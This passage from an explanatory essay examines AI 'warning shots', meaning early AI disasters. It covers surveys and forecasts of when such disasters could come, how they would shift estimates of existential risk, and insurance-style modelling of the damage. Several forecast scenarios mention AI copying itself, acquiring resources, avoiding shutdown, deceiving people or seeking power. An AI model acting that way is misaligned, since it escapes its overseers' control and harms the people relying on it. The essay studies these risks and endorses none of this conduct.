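Bensinger doubted such improvements were likely, because many things would have to go right at once. A frightening event might make people more afraid in general, but it wouldn't teach them what to fear or what to do. They would respond with the ideas they already had, and bad rules made in a hurry could be hard to remove. Strict regulation might mainly slow the most careful developers, and a public backlash might turn machine-learning researchers against safety work. A government might also ban private development and build the AI itself, which he thought would probably go worse. One reader objected that a warning shot is specific, useful evidence, not a random disturbance. Bensinger agreed that it wasn't random but still expected any large effects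 to be hard to predict.

The most helpful warning shot Bensinger could imagine was a purely accidental disaster caused by a narrow AI system, 20 to 40 years before AGI. It would make serious technical people more willing to discuss frightening outcomes, and might delay AGI by about five years. In the formula, an incident that early is nearly useless unless its lessons last a very long time. Bensinger could favour it because he hoped it would change what researchers felt able to say, and that change might last for decades even if nobody learned anything technical from the accident. He suspected that AGI was less than 20 years away, and after the progress of 2026 that looks very likely.

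### When experts expect the first disaster

Much larger estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the median member of the public gave 35 percent.

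These estimates conflict with Bensinger's 12 percent less than they seem to. Their threshold of fifty deaths is much lower than his, and the event doesn't have to shock anyone to count. He also thought AI would probably destroy the world before a warning shot happened.

Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it occurs, has a one in four chance of happening by 2031 and an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If both forecasts were right, the first disaster would probably come after that milestone, and possibly too late to be of any use. But the two forecasts don't fit together well, because faster progress would probably make disasters happen sooner too.

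Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. An accident like the hospital failure is close to what they expected.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress until 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale occurred.

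### Forecasts that depend on a warning shot

Other surveys have asked directly how a disaster would change people's estimates of existential risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic at 0.1 percent.

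One question described a single disaster by 2030, in which AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days. Another described a disaster that causes at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, followed within three years by one at least ten times as large. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, and later spent about an hour on the second question. The table gives each group's median answers. The researchers calculated the last column from the participants' other answers.

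| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Existential risk if it happens | Existential risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster, ten-minute forecast | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Two growing disasters, ten-minute forecast | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two growing disasters, one-hour forecast | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
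| | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The sceptics' estimates rose in every case, and in the one-hour forecast they rose thirteenfold. The concerned group's estimates rose in both ten-minute forecasts but fell in the one-hour forecast. Perhaps the extra time led them to think about how governments would respond. But with only 11 people in the group, a few changed answers can move the median a lot, so this drop is weak evidence that disasters help.

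Participants also disagreed about whether a less deadly warning should raise or lower their estimates of risk. In another question, they had to suppose that evaluators had found AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One concerned participant thought this would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and didn't know which effect was larger. A sceptic, considering an AI caught grabbing resources during a harmless task, thought a limited incident could reduce risk by alerting people, but physical harm that continued or grew would suggest that the expected safeguards weren't working.

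The two groups also differed greatly on what counts as early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. A disaster in 2030 would come 15 years before that change by the concerned group's median forecast and 420 years before it by the sceptics'. The sceptics may have been alarmed partly because such a disaster would come much earlier than they expected.

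In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters and 11 experts more specific questions. Seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each one. On average, the superforecasters gave a 0.25 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 16.8 percent. The table shows how many times higher their estimates would be after each event.

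| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 13.4 times | 1.9 times |
| By 2030, a costly incident reveals that a leading company's AI deceived people | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI because it has sought power | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 23.2 times | Not asked |

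The 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, whose estimate rose a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent. The other seven barely changed theirs on average. One strong opinion also pushed up the figure in the last row. McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on these ratings, and the groups showed no statistically significant difference in how informative they found any individual question.

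Even so, nearly all the average estimates in both studies go up after a warning shot. If we took them as measures of a disaster's effect, we would conclude that a disaster makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

### Why these forecasts don't measure the effect of a disaster

A disaster can change an estimate of risk by changing what people do afterwards and by revealing that AI was more dangerous than they thought. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have read their questions as asking about only the first effect or about both. Based on the written explanations, they think most participants read them as asking about both, so the answers don't show whether participants thought the event itself would be good or bad.

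An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that we live in a dangerous world, where the existential risk is 50 percent, and a 70 percent chance that we live in a safer one, where it is 5 percent. A mid-sized disaster has a 40 percent chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 5 percent chance in the safer one. If it happens, people respond well and cut the existential risk by a fifth, to 40 percent in the dangerous world or 4 percent in the safer one.

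If the disaster happens, there is a 77 percent chance that we live in the dangerous world, and the overall risk is about 32 percent. If it doesn't happen, the risk is about 15 percent. A forecaster would therefore be correct to report that risk is about twice as high after a disaster, even though the disaster reduced it in both worlds.

Some of the questions also include a bad response as part of the event they describe. The million-death question specifies that a panel of experts finds no noticeable reduction in risk from the world's response. The question about two growing disasters is less explicit, but the second disaster can happen only if nobody prevents it after the first. A forecaster could therefore give a high estimate of risk after either event and still think that a disaster followed by a good response would help.

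The same problem affects forecasts about responses. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put existential risk at 9 percent if countries had enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and at 22 percent if they hadn't. Part of that gap presumably reflects the kind of world in which governments can agree on a pause, rather than the effect of the pause itself.

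Researchers could get closer to the causal effect by asking forecasters about two versions of the same fault, such as the hospital near miss and the hospital disaster. The AI is identical in both, so the difference between a forecaster's two estimates should mainly reflect how people would respond to the deaths. The same forecaster could then answer again, supposing the fault happened ten years, two years and two months before transformative AI. The existing questions use calendar deadlines instead, so each participant has to judge how close 2030 is to transformative AI.

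### Estimating the damage beforehand

Officials don't have to wait for a disaster to set policy if they can estimate the damage in advance. Economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a technology that could transform the whole economy but also do damage on various scales. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the best policy in this model, including taxes and regulation, as depending on whether damage crosses certain thresholds. Carpenter and colleagues ask how anyone would know how large the damage would be, and whether policymakers would ever estimate it before it happened.

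Their own model borrows from insurance. Total losses up to a given date are the sum of the losses from each event so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

Here t is the time since counting began, N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive at random at some average rate. The expected loss per year is that rate multiplied by the average loss per event.

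Suppose that hospital disasters happen once every ten years on average and that each kills 3,000 people. At the US government's value of $13.7 million for preventing a death, each disaster is a loss of about $41 billion, so the expected loss is $4.1 billion a year. Suppose also that strict regulation is worthwhile once the expected loss passes $3 billion a year. Officials who rely on the record have a 61 percent chance of seeing no disaster in the first five years, in which case they estimate the loss at zero and wrongly do nothing. If they see one, they estimate the loss at $8.2 billion a year, which is twice the true figure but still leads them to the right policy.

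Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past experience. To counter it, they propose having one group write detailed stories of disasters that haven't happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the groups repeat the process.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time of day and wind. A comparable exercise for AI could specify the hospitals, the controller and the number of staff who can still work a ventilator by hand. Officials who had already thought through that failure could start acting sooner after a real one, which would lower L in the formula.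 They might also notice, before anyone died, that there was no manual backup.

In Carpenter and colleagues' model, the exercise turns events that nobody has imagined into events that people have imagined but not yet seen. It also makes analysts assign probabilities to frightening stories, which can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove all uncertainty. People will probably learn about some AI failures only when they happen, as they did with the cracks in the Comet's cabin.
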